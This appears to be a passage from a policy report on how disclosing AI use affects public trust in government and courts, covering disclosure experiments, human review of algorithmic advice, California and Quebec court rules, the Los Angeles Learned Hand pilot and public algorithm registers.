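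To show whether safeguards fully offset the effect of disclosure, a single experiment would have to compare undisclosed AI use, disclosure alone, and disclosure with safeguards. In a hypothetical case, people rate a decision 5.0 out of 7 when they assume an official made it, 4.4 when they learn that AI was used, and 4.7 when they also get a good explanation. One experiment would correctly find that disclosure lowers the rating by 0.6 points, and another that explanation raises it by 0.3, but the rating would still be 0.3 points lower than if nobody had known about the AI.

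The public's response also depends on the task. Schilke and Reimann asked about people whose own effort was part of what they offered, such as a professor who grades essays. Few people expect that kind of personal effort from a benefits office, so they may object less to its use of software as long as someone will listen to their complaints.

### Whether a human reviewer is a real safeguard

The safeguard institutions promise most often is that a person makes the final decision. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, 2022) tested how well people judge the advice they get in three Dutch experiments. They first looked for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. Participants who received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than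 when it came from a human expert.

In the second experiment, 904 citizens in the role of decision-makers followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person they were judging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Having a person in charge did not remove the bias. It was about as strong for human advice as for algorithmic advice, so the algorithm did not create it.

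The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. That is reassuring, but the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, and that alertness could fade.

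A biased reviewer can still prevent many mistakes. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags 100 families for benefit fraud, half of them from a group stereotyped as dishonest. The reviewer clears 20 of the 50 families in that group and 30 of the other 50. Wrong accusations fall from 100 to 50, but 30 of the remaining 50 are against the stereotyped group, although the algorithm had treated both groups alike. The agency could truthfully announce that human review had halved wrong accusations, but a family from that group would have good reason to feel unfairly treated.

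An agency could show that its reviewers check the algorithm's results by publishing how often they change them, broken down by group. However, a reviewer who changes nothing may not be checking, or the algorithm may be very accurate. Spot checks that give reviewers deliberately wrong advice would distinguish the two.

### California's narrow duty to disclose

California's courts considered a broad duty to disclose AI use and rejected it. In March 2025, the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, asked for comments on a draft that would have required courts to disclose AI use whenever AI output made up a "substantial portion" of a text for the public. The draft covered court staff, and judges when they were not deciding cases. Twelve commenters wanted changes to the disclosure provisions. Some wanted courts to disclose any use, and others thought a duty was unnecessary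 or that nobody could tell what "substantial" meant.

The task force then narrowed its draft. It explained in its report, in the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), that a broad duty would cover harmless uses such as legal research with a trusted tool, and that the label "might cause unjustified mistrust" because readers may conclude that no human was involved even if the label explains otherwise. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's headline study did assume full automation when the label had no explanation, but a short explanation corrected them.

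Under the final text of the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), courts that allow generative AI must require disclosure only if the published work "consists entirely" of AI output. The label must then name the system and describe how the court used it. A separate standard advises judges to consider disclosing AI use when they use it for work on rulings. Most of the state's 58 superior courts have chosen to allow generative AI, according to Law360's *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (2026).

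The task force weighed the mistrust that a label can cause, but a missing label also affects suspicion. Suppose judges had AI help with 20 of 100 rulings and edited all 20. Under the narrow rule, none of the 20 needs a label, so a litigant with an unlabelled ruling should think there is a 20% chance that AI was involved. If judges had to disclose any AI help and did so nine times out of ten, 18 rulings would carry a label. Two of the other 82 would involve AI, a chance of about 2%. A broad duty would therefore reduce trust in the labelled rulings but protect judges who wrote theirs unaided from suspicion.

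### The Learned Hand pilot

In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country, began testing Learned Hand, a program that combines language models from several companies. About six civil judges and their research attorneys have access to it. It can summarise hundreds of pages of filings and draft tentative rulings, which judges issue before a hearing so both sides know what to argue about. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that the program can use samples of a judge's writing, and that the judge must review and edit every draft.

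The Los Angeles County Superior Court announced the pilot partnership in March and stressed that the technology would not replace judges' decisions, according to the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool to help judges* (2026). But a public announcement does not tell litigants whether a judge used the tool in their own cases. Mihalovich and Johnson report in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, published by the news organisation CalMatters that May, that the court and its counterpart in Riverside County refused to say whether plaintiffs knew of tests on their cases. Both courts' policies require disclosure only for documents written entirely with AI.

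Judges in the Los Angeles pilot must edit each AI draft, so no ruling should consist entirely of AI text. This requirement protects litigants from unchecked drafts, but it also means the court never has to tell them about the AI, whether the judge changes one sentence or rewrites the whole analysis.

The court's descriptions of the pilot are hard to reconcile. A spokesperson said the pilot tested the tool on motions that judges had already decided, separately from live cases, and that adoption was months or years away. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, said the six judges and their attorneys were using it mainly for research, summaries and help in drafting tentative rulings. The contract, worth about $314,000, permits testing on live cases. The judges may have been redrafting old rulings for practice, but a litigant could not tell from the two statements.

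Riverside's test is smaller, with a $10,000 agreement and seven attorneys who mostly draft research memos. Its chief executive, Jason Galkin, said they were not using the tool for tentative rulings.

Critics worried most about how the tool's use might expand. The Los Angeles contract allows its use on motions to suppress evidence and on requests for relief from people already convicted. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, called such use his greatest concern, since a mistake could send the wrong person to prison or free the wrong one. Two judges who spoke anonymously had heard colleagues suggest that the tool might help with petitions under the state's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One of the two judges feared that judges would "get stuck to that initial analysis" and said such use would erode public confidence.

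Slayton and Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, denied any plan to use the tool for those petitions, although the court confirmed that the contract would permit it. Klapper also argues more broadly that a program is easier to test for bias than a person. That is a fair point, but it would be more persuasive if the company had published its test results. The court could also test the judge's fear of getting stuck by giving several judges the same motion from an old case, some with an AI draft for one side, some with a draft for the other and some with none, and comparing their rulings.

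### What the Los Angeles poll can show

Trust in the Los Angeles court did not visibly fall after the pilot began. In a poll the court commissioned in May 2026, 67% of 1,000 adults in the county had a great deal of trust or some trust in it, compared with 64% in an earlier poll, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Poll finds rising public trust in LA County Superior Court*. The earlier poll dates from February 2025, a year before the pilot, according to First Legal's *Survey Results Reveal Higher Trust in the Superior Court*.

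If both polls were random samples of 1,000 people, the margin of error for the change would be:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,000) = 0.042

The true change could then range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Even if trust did rise, the pilot could have done some harm, because trust might have risen further without it.

Most people also probably didn't know about the pilot. In Kolmogorov Law's small poll, 73% of Californians were unaware of such uses. If the other 27% had each become 10 percentage points less likely to trust the court, overall trust would have fallen by only 2.7 points, which two polls of this size could easily miss. The fieldwork ended on 18 May, about a week before CalMatters published its investigation.

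The poll's questions on AI did not help much either. Of those asked, 57% supported AI tools that help people find information, fill in forms or use court services, while 46% were concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. These answers don't show whether people would accept a chatbot that drafts rulings, which is very different from one that finds the right form. Next year, the court could learn more by telling a random half of respondents about the pilot before asking whether they trust the court, and asking the other half the same question without mentioning AI.

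### Quebec's limits on judges

Quebec's courts chose to restrict AI use itself. In March 2026, *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court decision cited cases that did not exist. According to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*, the decision was a commercial fraud judgment for more than $120 million, and the defendants are appealing, partly over what they call fake Supreme Court precedents. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

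A month later, another judge of the same court annulled a decision by the arbitrator Michel Jeanniot because it relied on invented legal authorities, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). The court was enforcing a standard against an outsider while one of its own rulings was suspected of breaking it.

The *La Presse* story made work on common rules more urgent, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). Quebec's chief judges announced guidelines for all the province's courts on 4 September. Their announcement, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), lists reassuring the public among their aims and states that generative AI cannot do any part of the work of judging.

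The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* state that judges should not use generative AI to reason about the law, weigh evidence, assess credibility, decide the outcome or draft any part of their reasons. Judges may consider using it for limited tasks, such as compiling a chronology of facts they have already identified, summarizing testimony in purely descriptive terms or searching a particular document. They may also use it to correct the language of their own texts, except draft judgments.

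The guidelines let AI report what a witness said but not select what is relevant, a distinction judges may find hard to follow. Cutting three days of testimony to two pages means leaving most of it out, and a detail that seems minor in the summary may decide the case. The guidelines reduce this risk by requiring the judge to check the summary against the recording, transcript or notes, but checking takes up much of the time the summary saved.

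The guidelines are less strict than the announcement may suggest. They are presented as recommendations, although some passages read like prohibitions, and they do not require disclosure of AI use to the parties. Judges can use an optional checklist at the end to consider whether "hypothetical disclosure" of a planned use would harm public confidence. A judge may answer that question too generously, especially if nobody will check the answer.

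The checklist also suggests that judges form their own analysis before consulting AI and keep a record of it. This could be useful well beyond Quebec. If someone later accused a judge of letting a machine decide, dated notes would be much better evidence than a denial, because they would at least show that the judge had reached a view first. But judges would have to be willing to release the notes, and courts traditionally keep deliberations secret.

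A public promise to keep AI out of judging also makes the consequences worse if judges use AI anyway. Some Quebec judges were already using it on their own, without oversight, by 2024, according to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). Even so, the guidelines give appeal courts and litigants a clearer standard than they had in March, when it was uncertain what judges were allowed to do with AI.

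The Canadian Judicial Council updated its national guidelines for federally appointed judges in October to distinguish permitted, limited and prohibited uses of AI, according to Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*.

### A tax judge who disclosed his method

A British judge went further than any of these rules require. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax case, Judge Christopher McNall was deciding a dispute about the disclosure of documents. He stated in the decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the papers, had checked the summaries for accuracy, and had not used AI for legal research. He explained that he thought the case suitable because both sides had argued in writing, there was no hearing, and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty.

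Official guidance did not require the judge to describe his preparatory work, but doing so showed the losing side where to look for mistakes. If an AI summary had left out a key argument, the lawyers could compare the decision with their written submissions and appeal. A bare statement that "AI assisted with this decision" would have raised the same suspicion without giving them anything to check.

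It is less clear whether McNall's statement protected trust. It should have kept readers from assuming that AI had decided the case, but participants in Schilke and Reimann's experiments lost trust despite similar assurances. No experiment seems to have tested such a specific statement on people who had just lost a case, and lawyers arguing about procedure may react very differently from a parent in a custody dispute.

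### Public registers of algorithms

A government can also disclose the algorithms it uses in one place before anyone asks. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in 2022. In the United Kingdom, central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools in a standard format. A typical entry describes what the tool does, what data it uses and who is responsible for it.

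There is little evidence that ordinary citizens read these registers or trust an agency more because of them. The experiments give some reason to expect a small effect. In Horvath and colleagues' study, public details of how an algorithm worked had little influence on participants' choices, and Grimmelikhuijsen found access to the algorithm less valuable than an explanation. People who are refused a permit want to know why, but a register entry only describes the system in general.

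Registers may still reduce suspicion through the people who read them, such as journalists, researchers and lawyers. For example, an early public entry for Chinook could have told Canadian immigration lawyers what the software did and whether it contained AI. This could have prevented complaints about secrecy, even if the lawyers still objected to the software itself.

That protection depends on a complete register. If an agency lists ten programs and a reporter finds an eleventh, the omission looks deliberate even if someone just forgot it. General-purpose chatbots are the hardest to list, because staff can start using one for a new task without buying anything or telling anyone. No register would have listed the Copilot search at West Midlands Police, because the force's leaders did not know about it.
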